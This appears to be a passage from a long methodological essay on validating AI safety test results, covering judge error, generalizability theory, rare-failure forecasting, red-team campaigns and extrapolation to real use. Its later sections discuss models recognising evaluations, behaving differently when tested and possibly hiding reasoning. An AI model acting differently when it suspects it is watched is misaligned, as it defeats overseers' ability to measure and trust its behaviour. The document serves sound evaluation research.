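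Zhu makes a related objection to the study by Choi and colleagues. They calculated what share of the variation in estimated quality reflects real differences between samples rather than uncertainty in the estimates. Following a convention in psychology, they required a value of at least 0.7 and took a lower one as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu replies that the value also depends on how much the samples differ. If a chatbot answers almost every self-harm scenario safely, there is little variation to detect, and even an excellent judge could score below 0.7.

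Results from the original study support the objection. GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a dialogue reply sounded had a reliability of 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. The finer scale may well have produced better measurements, but the model was the same, so a fixed reliability cut-off cannot show whether a model is capable of judging.

Zhu proposes four lines for any report on a judge:

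1. A description of the graded material beside every reliability value, including the number of answers and how much their correct scores vary.
2. Each coefficient's value on the gold labels, next to its value on the judge's labels.
3. A clear label for the dependability index Φ(λ), a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so that nobody reads it as accuracy. With a pass mark of five points, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were 92.8% accurate, but Φ(λ) was 0.600. For the error-free verdicts it was only 0.543.
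4. The judge's false-accept and false-reject rates against gold labels, overall and for each line of the checklist, with confidence intervals.

Only the error rates describe the judge itself. Haiku was lenient, since it gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. A safety developer could report misses in the same way for each kind of harm, such as giving information about methods or agreeing with a user's hopelessness.

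The validity argument also has to report how many verdicts are missing. If the 30 answers without usable output counted as errors, Haiku's accuracy at that pass mark would drop from 92.8% to 79.5%. A safety judge might refuse to label the most dangerous responses, and leaving those out would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

Zhu's experiment covered one judge and answers to 13 science questions, so its error rates do not carry over to safety tests. The central objection still applies to those tests because it follows from the formulas. The objection is that one judge's labels under one prompt are not enough to separate the judge's errors from features of the material. Varying the judge or the wording would supply some of the missing information, but measuring how often the judge is right still requires gold labels.

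### Correcting the unsafe rate

Once the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the observed rate. The judge's flags are a mixture of unsafe responses it caught and safe ones it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

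Suppose the invented developer's judge has 80% sensitivity, about the same as VERA-MH's judges had for the most harmful behaviour. If it flags 20 of 1,000 responses, the result depends heavily on its specificity.

| Specificity | Calculation | True unsafe rate | False flags among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 / 0.80 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.01 / 0.79 | about 1.3% | about 10 |
| 98% | 0 / 0.78 | 0% | 20 |

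A difference of two percentage points in specificity changes the estimated number of unsafe responses in the test from 25 to zero. If specificity were 97%, the formula would give a negative rate, a sign that at least one input is wrong or that chance has affected the count. OpenAI describes the same problem with false positives in finding rare conversations about suicide, and compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

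Estimating specificity this precisely takes many labels. Suppose clinicians confirm that 300 responses are safe, and the judge passes all 300. A judge with 99% specificity would do this about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The usual 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 98.8% to 100%, even if all 300 responses are independent. The true unsafe rate could then be anywhere from about 1.0% to 2.5%. To raise the interval's lower limit to 99.9%, the judge would have to pass about 3,700 safe responses without a mistake.

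Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because a random sample contains few unsafe responses. If 2% of the chatbot's responses are unsafe, a sample of 300 would contain about six. If the judge caught five of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 36% to almost 100%. The developer could add unsafe responses from other sources, but if those are more blatant than the chatbot's usual failures, the sensitivity estimate will be too high.

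Clinicians could label every response in a test this small. The doctors in the mental-health audit rated a median of 16 exchanges in 22 minutes and earned $65 a session. At that pace and price, three doctors could each label all 1,000 responses for about $12,000 in total. The developer would then not need to correct for the judge's errors, and would have gold labels for checking the judge on larger tests.

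The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors in the test as in the validation sample. A new version of the chatbot may fail in different ways, for example by warmly agreeing with users who feel hopeless instead of giving them cold replies. If the judge is worse at spotting warm agreement, the flagged rate could fall while the true rate rises, even if the same judge rates both versions.

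### Whether expert consensus should be the standard

All of these calculations treat the clinicians' consensus as correct, but Jafari and colleagues argue that it may not be. They interviewed their three psychiatrists and found that each applied a coherent clinical approach. One put safety first, another prioritized the relationship with the user, and the third gave more weight to culture. A reply that immediately sends a user to a crisis line might satisfy the first psychiatrist but strike the second as a way of ending the conversation. The average of their scores could describe a standard that none of them holds. On this view, adding more raters would make the average more precise without settling who is right, so developers should keep the individual labels.

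Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common these approaches are in the profession. Some of the low agreement may also come from the responses being similar in quality, which lowers the ICC. But the psychiatrists also differed consistently in strictness, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which similar responses would not explain.

VERA-MH suggests that a more specific rubric can produce much better agreement, but the rubric may do so by leaving out the difficult part. Clinicians can easily agree on whether a chatbot asked about suicide. Their approaches would differ on whether it asked at the right moment and in words that the user could accept, which may matter more to the user. A developer that keeps only the questions on which raters agree may end up with reliable labels for a narrower construct.

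Even if the clinicians agreed completely, they could still be wrong about harm. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, so clinicians may also misjudge which replies will put someone in danger.

Henselmans and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't require a correct answer. They ask a model critical questions about its reasoning and grade whether its defence is acceptable, relevant and sufficient. This can expose contradictions and false premises, which is useful where people disagree about values. It is a poor substitute for clinical labels, because a chatbot could defend a harmful reply very well. It also still depends on human judgment, since people decided the cases where the two LLM judges disagreed.

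How much this dispute matters depends on the developer's claim. If the claim is that clinicians would call about 2% of the responses unsafe, clinicians' labels are the right standard, and their disagreement belongs in the result. Suppose three clinicians label all 1,000 responses. All three agree that 8 are unsafe, at least two mark 20 as unsafe, and at least one marks 60. The developer can report rates of 0.8%, 2% and 6%, and explain which one it used for the release decision and why. If it reports only the majority's 2%, nobody outside the company will know that another 40 responses were each marked unsafe by one clinician, or be able to read them and judge whether the objections were sound.

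## Whether another sample of prompts, runs and raters would give the same score

Even if every label is correct, the 2% describes only 1,000 answers to 200 scenarios. The developer wants it to hold for scenarios its writers didn't think of, answers the chatbot has yet to give, and other competent judges. Extending the result in this way is Kane's generalization inference. People usually support it with a margin of error, but a margin of error reflects only the sources of variation included in the calculation.

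### Which scenarios the 2% represents

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do across all similar questions the test could have contained. The model's average score on the test can estimate both, but it is a less certain estimate of generalized accuracy, because a different draw of questions would have given a different average. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not across the wider population. The guidance concerns questions with right answers, but the distinction applies equally to an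 unsafe rate.

The hypothetical developer wrote its list by hand and can't identify a wider population that the list was drawn from, and no formula can turn the list into a random sample. The 2% figure is probably too high for self-harm scenarios in general if the developer looked for difficult cases, and too low if it wrote down the obvious ones. A margin of error would not reveal either problem.

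The developer could fix this by building the pool of scenarios first. Clinicians could list the features that matter, such as the user's level of risk, age and openness, and then write 5,000 scenarios that cover the combinations. The developer would draw 200 of them at random, and the score on those 200 would support a claim about all 5,000. A developer that can't do this can still calculate a margin of error, but it should tell readers that it is treating hand-written scenarios as if they were a random sample.

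Some of the conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka set for this inference can be relaxed. For example, a random sample from an existing pool can replace independent draws from one distribution, and a rough claim needs fewer items than an exact one.

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, which breaks the condition that the items be independent of the model. The chatbot may then handle the 200 test scenarios well and others badly, and repeating the test would not reveal this. To check, the developer can draw a second set of scenarios from the same pool and keep it from everyone who works on the chatbot. If the chatbot's unsafe rate is 2% on the old set and 5% on the new one, the old score no longer represents the pool.

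Reusing a test causes a milder form of dependence. Suppose the developer tests five versions of its chatbot on the same scenarios and keeps the one with the lowest unsafe rate. If all five have a true rate of 2%, and chance moves each score by about 0.3 percentage points, the lowest score will average about 1.65%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a public example in which 27 private variants of Llama 4 were tested on a popular leaderboard before launch, and only the top scorer's result was published. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that reuse can widen the margin of error considerably, though it does not always invalidate the inference.

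### How much 1,000 answers are worth

Suppose the developer has drawn its scenarios at random and avoided contamination. The textbook standard error for a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 2% ± 0.9 points.

That calculation treats the 1,000 answers as independent, but they come in groups of five. A chatbot that mishandles a scenario once is likely to mishandle it again, so the second answer provides less new information than an answer to a different scenario would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the answers within a group are. With m answers in each group, the design effect is:

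design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the effective sample size for 1,000 answers is about 333 and the interval widens to ± 1.5 points. If all 20 unsafe answers came from 4 scenarios, ρ would be 1 and the test would in effect have found 4 failures in 200 trials, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%.

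The scenarios may also come in groups, because writers often produce many of them from a few templates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much this reduces the effective sample size. With ten scenarios per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between scenarios from the same template, the design effect is 1.9, so 200 scenarios would give about as precise an estimate as 105 independent ones.

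*The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It treated 8,830 responses as independent, although they answered only 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.171, but each prompt appeared about 25 times, so the effective sample was about 1,716 and the published intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow. The paper discloses the problem, and its main findings held in a reanalysis by prompt.

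Some reports leave out what a reader would need to make this correction. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, which reports a test with five responses to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do so. Users' exposure to harm depends on the share of responses that are harmful, but the card omits how many of the 1,640 responses were. If each flagged prompt produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

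### Separating the sources of error

Classical test theory, the older approach to reliability, puts all measurement error into a single term. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) calls this the approach's main limitation and presents generalizability theory as the remedy. Lee Cronbach and colleagues gave the first full account of generalizability theory in 1972, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is a standard reference.

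In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is whatever is being scored, such as a student in an examination or a model in an AI evaluation. The facets are the conditions of measurement that could have been different, such as the scenario, the run, the judge and the wording of the judge's instructions. Each facet has a variance component, a number that describes how much scores vary when that facet changes. Combinations of facets have variance components too, because one judge may be stricter than the others only on a particular scenario.

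An evaluator first runs a generalizability study, or G study, to estimate the variance components. Ideally the study is fully crossed, with every judge labeling every response. It also needs several runs of each scenario. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter in the textbook by Truong and Koyejo, explains that an evaluator with a single response cannot tell a model's particular weakness on an item from bad luck. The evaluator then runs a decision study, or D study, which uses the components to predict the error of other designs before anyone runs them.

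For the invented developer, suppose a G study gives this formula for the variance of the unsafe rate:

V = 0.0100/scenarios + 0.0096/responses + 0.0001/judges

The first term reflects differences between scenarios, and the second differences between answers to the same scenario. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which took eight responses to each of 200 prompts, derives the same split from basic probability. The third term means that the standard deviation of judges' overall unsafe rates is one percentage point (√0.0001 = 0.01), so one competent judge might find 1% of answers unsafe and another 3%.

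With 200 scenarios, 1,000 responses and one judge, V is 0.00005 + 0.0000096 + 0.0001, or about 0.00016. The standard error is its square root, 1.26 points, so the uncertainty is nearly three times as large as in the first calculation. An interval of 2% ± 2.5 points would include negative rates, so the developer would need a method designed for rates near zero. The D study then compares ways to reduce the uncertainty.

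| Design | Scenarios | Responses | Judges | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 200 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.26 points |
| Five times as many answers per scenario | 200 | 5,000 | 1 | 1.23 points |
| One answer to each of 1,000 scenarios | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.09 points |
| Ten times as many scenarios | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| Four judges | 200 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.92 points |
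| Four judges, one answer to each of 1,000 scenarios | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.67 points |

Repeating the same scenarios barely reduces the standard error. Adding three judges reduces it more than using ten times as many scenarios, because with a single judge the standard error cannot fall below one point, however many scenarios are used. The formula assumes that judges' errors are independent, and it leaves out their disagreements about particular responses, which a full G study would include.

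The developer could object that it always uses the same judge, so variation between judges is irrelevant. Generalizability theory lets an evaluator treat a facet such as the judge as fixed, which limits the conclusion to that judge, or as random, which means the judge stands for others who could have taken its place. Fixing the judge removes the last term and reduces the standard error to 0.77 points, but the claim is then only that this judge would mark about 2% of answers unsafe. A reader who wants to know what other competent judges would find has to include that term, and the developer cannot estimate it from a test with one judge.

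### Ranking models and meeting a limit

Some errors matter for one use of a score and not for another. If a judge is too strict with every model to the same degree, all the unsafe rates go up and the ranking stays the same. But a developer that has promised to release a model only if its unsafe rate is below 3% could measure a rate above that limit because of the judge.

Generalizability theory therefore defines two kinds of error. Relative error includes only the effects that can change the order of the objects, such as a judge being stricter with one model than with another. Absolute error also includes effects that move all the scores together. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of training slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives an example with three tasks and two raters. The variance between people is 0.25, the relative error variance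 is 0.09, and the absolute error variance is 0.12:

generalizability coefficient = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74

dependability index = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.12) = 0.68

The same test is thus more dependable for ranking people than for comparing each person with a fixed standard. Both coefficients also depend on how much the people differ, so a developer comparing one chatbot with one limit should instead report the standard error in percentage points.

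A comparison between two chatbots is more precise if both answer the same scenarios. In the example above, the difference between two unsafe rates would have a standard error of 1.09 points if the chatbots answered separate sets of 200. The standard error would be 0.69 points if they answered the same 200 and their results across scenarios correlated at 0.6, because a hard scenario raises both rates. A judge's general strictness also cancels out. To get the smaller standard error, the analyst has to keep both chatbots' answers to each scenario together in the calculation, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* advises.

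Ranking models on safety in general is much harder. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, and collected 60,112 scored responses. It estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for the models' average scores, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is wide despite the number of responses because the study covered only six models and four benchmarks. Dropping one benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58.

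The largest source of random variation in that study, at 58.8%, was that models that did well on one benchmark often did badly on another. Even a design with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would reach a coefficient of only about 0.51. Gringras concludes that the data do not support using a single composite score for release decisions. This agrees with the evidence that safety benchmarks measure several properties. If they do, a developer should report each property separately instead of adding benchmarks until the average becomes stable.

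### Which facets matter for language models

Under the invented formula, the judge accounts for 63% of the total variance, and at least one real safety test shows a similar pattern. Messing had three LLM judges label 141 responses that four models gave to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The judges labelled the responses repeatedly, with several wordings of their instructions.

Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Their disagreements about particular responses accounted for 16.7%, their different reactions to the wording for 12.4%, and the wording itself for less than 0.5%. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The projected reduction was only slightly larger at 120 times the original cost.

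With three judges, any estimate of how much judges vary is rough. The judges' share of the variance ranged from 68% to 83% when Messing left out one judge at a time. The responses also came from only 36 demonstration prompts. But the judges' share is large enough to give a safety developer good reason to include several judges in its own G study.

The result doesn't hold for tests with an answer key. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so adding questions helped most. A developer has to estimate the variance components for its own test, and Messing recommends a small pilot study for this.

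Leaving a large source of variation out of a confidence interval becomes more misleading as a test grows. Messing simulated this with 4,676 comparisons between chatbot answers, taking the average over three judges and five wordings as the correct value. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals from a single judge and wording contained the correct value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around that one judge's answer. Some published intervals omit even more sources of variation. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI resampled only the model's attempts at each problem, and acknowledged that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

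Developers sometimes run the same judge several times and take the majority verdict, but repeated verdicts can add much less information than verdicts from independent raters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had LLM judges decide ten times whether each answer was correct. The correlation between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Zhu suggests varying the rubric's wording to reveal variation that repeated runs miss, but in simulations three wordings gave only an imprecise estimate of that variation.

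Adding different judges helps more than repeating ratings with the same judge, but the judges' errors may still be related. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared seven language models with two trained human raters on 120 essays by students of Chinese. The human raters were more reliable overall, and combining human and AI scores improved reliability. This supports including clinicians among the raters instead of only adding models.

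Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, and combining models made the ratings agree less with student learning. Some of the error the models shared may come from the learning measure, which is noisy, and rating lessons is a different task from labelling unsafe answers. Still, a D study cannot detect errors that all the judges share, so the developer also needs the clinicians' labels.

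### When the test finds no failures

If the chatbot passes every scenario, then p = 0 and the textbook formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the developer can be certain the chatbot never fails.

A better approach is to find the highest true failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time. If the rate is p, the chance that 200 independent scenarios all produce safe answers is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives 200 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/200, or 1.5%. In general, after n independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

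A perfect score on 200 scenarios is therefore compatible with 1,500 unsafe conversations among the 100,000 that the developer expects each week, a rate of 1.5%. If the judge catches only 80% of unsafe answers, this limit rises to about 1.9%. Five safe answers per scenario would lower the 1.5% limit somewhat, but it would fall to 0.3% only if all 1,000 answers were independent. The table gives Kaur's calculations of how many independent trials without a failure are needed to rule out lower rates.

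| Rate to rule out | Unsafe conversations per week | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 299,572 |

Kaur objects to the conclusion that results with no failures are worthless. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A test of ordinary size can provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Developers can calculate in advance which kind of claim their test could support.

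### Forecasting rarer failures

If a system handles about 100,000 conversations a week, a failure in one of every 10,000 would happen about ten times. Few developers can have clinicians read the 30,000 transcripts needed to rule out a failure rate that high. Researchers have tried to estimate such rates with fewer samples.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes produce harmful answers. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

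To avoid taking 10,000 samples every time, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and sampled from that version. Then they corrected for the alteration:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of samples, and h is 1 if the judge calls answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction divides the answer's probability under the original model, p, by its probability under the unsafe version, q. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Estimates from 500 to 1,000 of these samples generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

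The method needs access to the model's weights, so most outside auditors could not use it on a commercial model. It also depends on the judge, and an accurate estimate for one request is a poor guide to the next, because harmless-looking changes in wording had large effects. One of 25 rewordings of a request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from about one in a million to 19%.

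A forecast for real use therefore has to cover requests that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, measures how the highest of these probabilities grows as requests are added, and extends that trend to a much larger number of requests. When it used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the invented developer, a forecast of ten failures a week could mean anywhere from one to a hundred. That is accurate enough to tell a rare problem from a common one, but not to show that a chatbot meets a strict limit.

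Such forecasts assume that later requests come from the same population as the tested ones and that the trend continues beyond the data. Angell and colleagues made successful forecasts by randomly splitting 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a "deployment" set. Both sets therefore probably contained versions of the same requests, whereas real users would also send requests unlike any of the 309. The forecasts are most useful for known kinds of failure, because a kind missing from the test set cannot affect the trend.

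### Users who search for failures

All these methods assume that the requests are in some sense a random draw, but an attacker tries different approaches until one works and then tells other people. The average over a pool of scenarios may be irrelevant to an attacker, who needs to find only the worst one.

This objection is sound if the 2% is used to estimate how well the chatbot would withstand attack. It does not undermine a claim about people in distress, because most of them are not trying to defeat the chatbot's safety training. The developer can state the two claims separately and support the one about attacks with a different kind of test.

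If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer each time, an attacker who only repeats it 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. For this kind of attacker, a developer can estimate the chance per attempt with Angell and colleagues' method and then decide how many attempts to allow.

Skilled attackers change their approach after each refusal, so their attempts are not independent. Kaur argues that the unit of analysis should therefore be the whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial. For a second trial, the developer needs another campaign that starts afresh, preferably with a different expert.

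A failed campaign can be strong evidence of safety, but only if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and failed against a safe one. In Kaur's illustration, experts break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. If the experts instead break 85% of safe models, one failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and five failures provide less evidence than the single failure in the first case.

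Those percentages are invented. To measure the real ones, developers would have to have the same experts attack models already known to be safe or unsafe. Kaur notes that developers routinely build suitable unsafe models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Even with those figures, the calculation covers only attacks the experts know, and the earlier campaigns provide no estimate of how often a method invented after release will work.

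## Whether behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use

With sound labels and a random sample, the hypothetical developer could defend an unsafe rate of about 2% across its whole pool of 5,000 scenarios. But people in distress will write their own messages to the chatbot, in about 100,000 conversations a week. The extrapolation inference is the step from the pool to those conversations, and running more scenarios from the pool does not strengthen it.

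Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog ask two questions at this step. The first is whether a situation like the test could plausibly arise in real use, which a developer can investigate by studying its users. The second is whether the model behaves in the test as it would outside it. Its behaviour depends partly on what it takes the situation to be, and recent models often take it to be a test.

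### What differs between the test and the product

| Difference | How it could change the unsafe rate | Evidence that would bridge the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Real people hint, joke and change the subject, while characters in written scenarios tend to get to the point. | Clinicians compare the scenarios with a sample of real conversations. |
| Conversation length | After 40 messages, the chatbot may have drifted into agreeing with the user. | The developer replays long real conversations and reports the rate by length. |
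| Tools | A chatbot that can search, remember or send messages has more ways to do harm. | The developer tests the product with its real tools and reviews the logs. |
| System prompts, the standing instructions from the business that runs the chatbot | An instruction to stay cheerful could suppress a question about suicide. | The developer repeats the test under prompts that customers use. |
| Safeguards | Filters lower the rate, but a customer may turn them off. | The developer tests the whole product and records how often the filters are off. |
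| Later versions | An update can change the chatbot's behaviour after the test. | The developer repeats the test at each update and checks its earlier forecasts. |
| Evaluation awareness | The chatbot may behave better or worse when it recognises a test. | Researchers add or remove the signs of a test and compare the results. |

Some of these differences make the product safer in use than in the test and others make it more dangerous, so the developer can't treat its test as a worst case.

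The format of a test can also change which model looks safer. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares it with the older Opus 5. On single requests, Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on tracking and surveillance. Tested as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The agent tests ran without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, so they are better evidence about the model than about the product.

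### Evidence from real conversations

A developer that already has a chatbot on the market can test a new one by replaying real conversations. It takes a random sample, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off just before one of the chatbot's replies. The new chatbot writes the missing reply, and clinicians or a validated judge label it. The test uses real users' messages, conversation lengths and system prompts, so it contains few signs that it is a test.

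The earlier replies in each transcript came from the old chatbot, though, so the new one has to continue a conversation that it might have led somewhere else. The replay also can't show how the user would have answered the new reply. Replays work less well for agents, because the new model may run a search that the old one didn't. The log has no results for that search, so someone has to make them up, and they may look fake.

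After release, the developer can compare the test results with records of real use. Suppose clinicians find that 2% of the test responses are unsafe, then label 1,000 randomly chosen conversations with people in distress and find 40 unsafe. The rate in use is about 4%, twice the rate in the test. The same clinicians should label both sets, because otherwise the rates could differ only because one group was stricter. The developer also has to identify which conversations involve people in distress. A keyword filter would find people who mention suicide but miss those who only hint at it, and they may be the people the chatbot handles worst.

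A single comparison is weak evidence about the next version, and a record of forecasts would be stronger. Before each release, the developer writes down a 95% interval for the rate in use, and afterwards it checks whether the observed rate fell inside. If its method is sound, three or more misses in ten releases would happen only about 1% of the time, so a developer with that many misses should stop trusting its extrapolation.

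Even labels on real conversations cover only what the chatbot wrote. To learn whether its replies helped or hurt anyone, the developer would need a field study, for instance one that randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of the chatbot and compares how many in each group go on to contact a crisis service.

### Biology tests and laboratory work

Researchers studying dangerous capabilities cannot wait for data from real use, because the event they need to predict is a user making a weapon. They can instead run a controlled trial with harmless tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Models of that period did well on written biology tests, so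 someone extrapolating from those scores would probably have expected a clear benefit.

The trial was too small to rule out a benefit. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, it would miss a doubling of the success rate roughly four times in five if 5% of novices would succeed unaided, and about one time in four if 20% would.

Batalis gives an example of why written tests may predict laboratory work poorly. Finding errors planted in published protocols does not show that a model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment, because the person at the bench must first notice what went wrong and describe it to the model.

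The models in the trial are also far behind current ones. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise Anthropic ran with Claude Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants' statements and the graders' estimates are opinions about what people could have done unaided, which are weaker evidence than results from a control group that tried. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not crossed its higher biology threshold, but he doubts that this kind of exercise would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

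### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

The easiest way to detect evaluation awareness is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports the rate of such remarks as 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who searched only the text would have concluded that awareness was falling. Training can make the text even less informative. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had accidentally trained on models' reasoning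 in a fraction of runs, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide what it is really thinking.

Researchers therefore look at internal activity too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool with two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One part turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. However, training does not reward a description for being true, so a fluent description can be wrong. The researchers checked their cases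 with other methods.

Anthropic used internal evidence of this kind for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the results from the system card. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

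UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a much higher figure, using a looser criterion. In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. The two figures are compatible because a model can consider the possibility without changing its behaviour.

### Why prevalence is not the effect

Neither percentage is an estimate of how much safer or more dangerous the model would be if it suspected nothing. The overall unsafe rate in a test is a mixture:

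test rate = a × r + (1 − a) × n

Here a is the share of scenarios that the model recognises as tests, r is its unsafe rate when it recognises them, and n is its unsafe rate when it does not. Suppose the invented chatbot scores 2% and recognises 43% of the scenarios. If recognition has no effect, n is also 2%. If recognition prevents every unsafe response, n is 2%/0.57, or 3.5%. But if the chatbot recognises 96% of the scenarios, n could be as high as 2%/0.04, or 50%. Recognition might also make unsafe responses more likely, in which case n could be zero.

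A high recognition rate is thus compatible with a wide range of effects on behaviour, so an evaluator has to measure the effect separately. Looking only at the unrecognised scenarios doesn't solve the problem, because at a 96% recognition rate about 40 of 1,000 responses would remain, probably to subtler scenarios than the rest.

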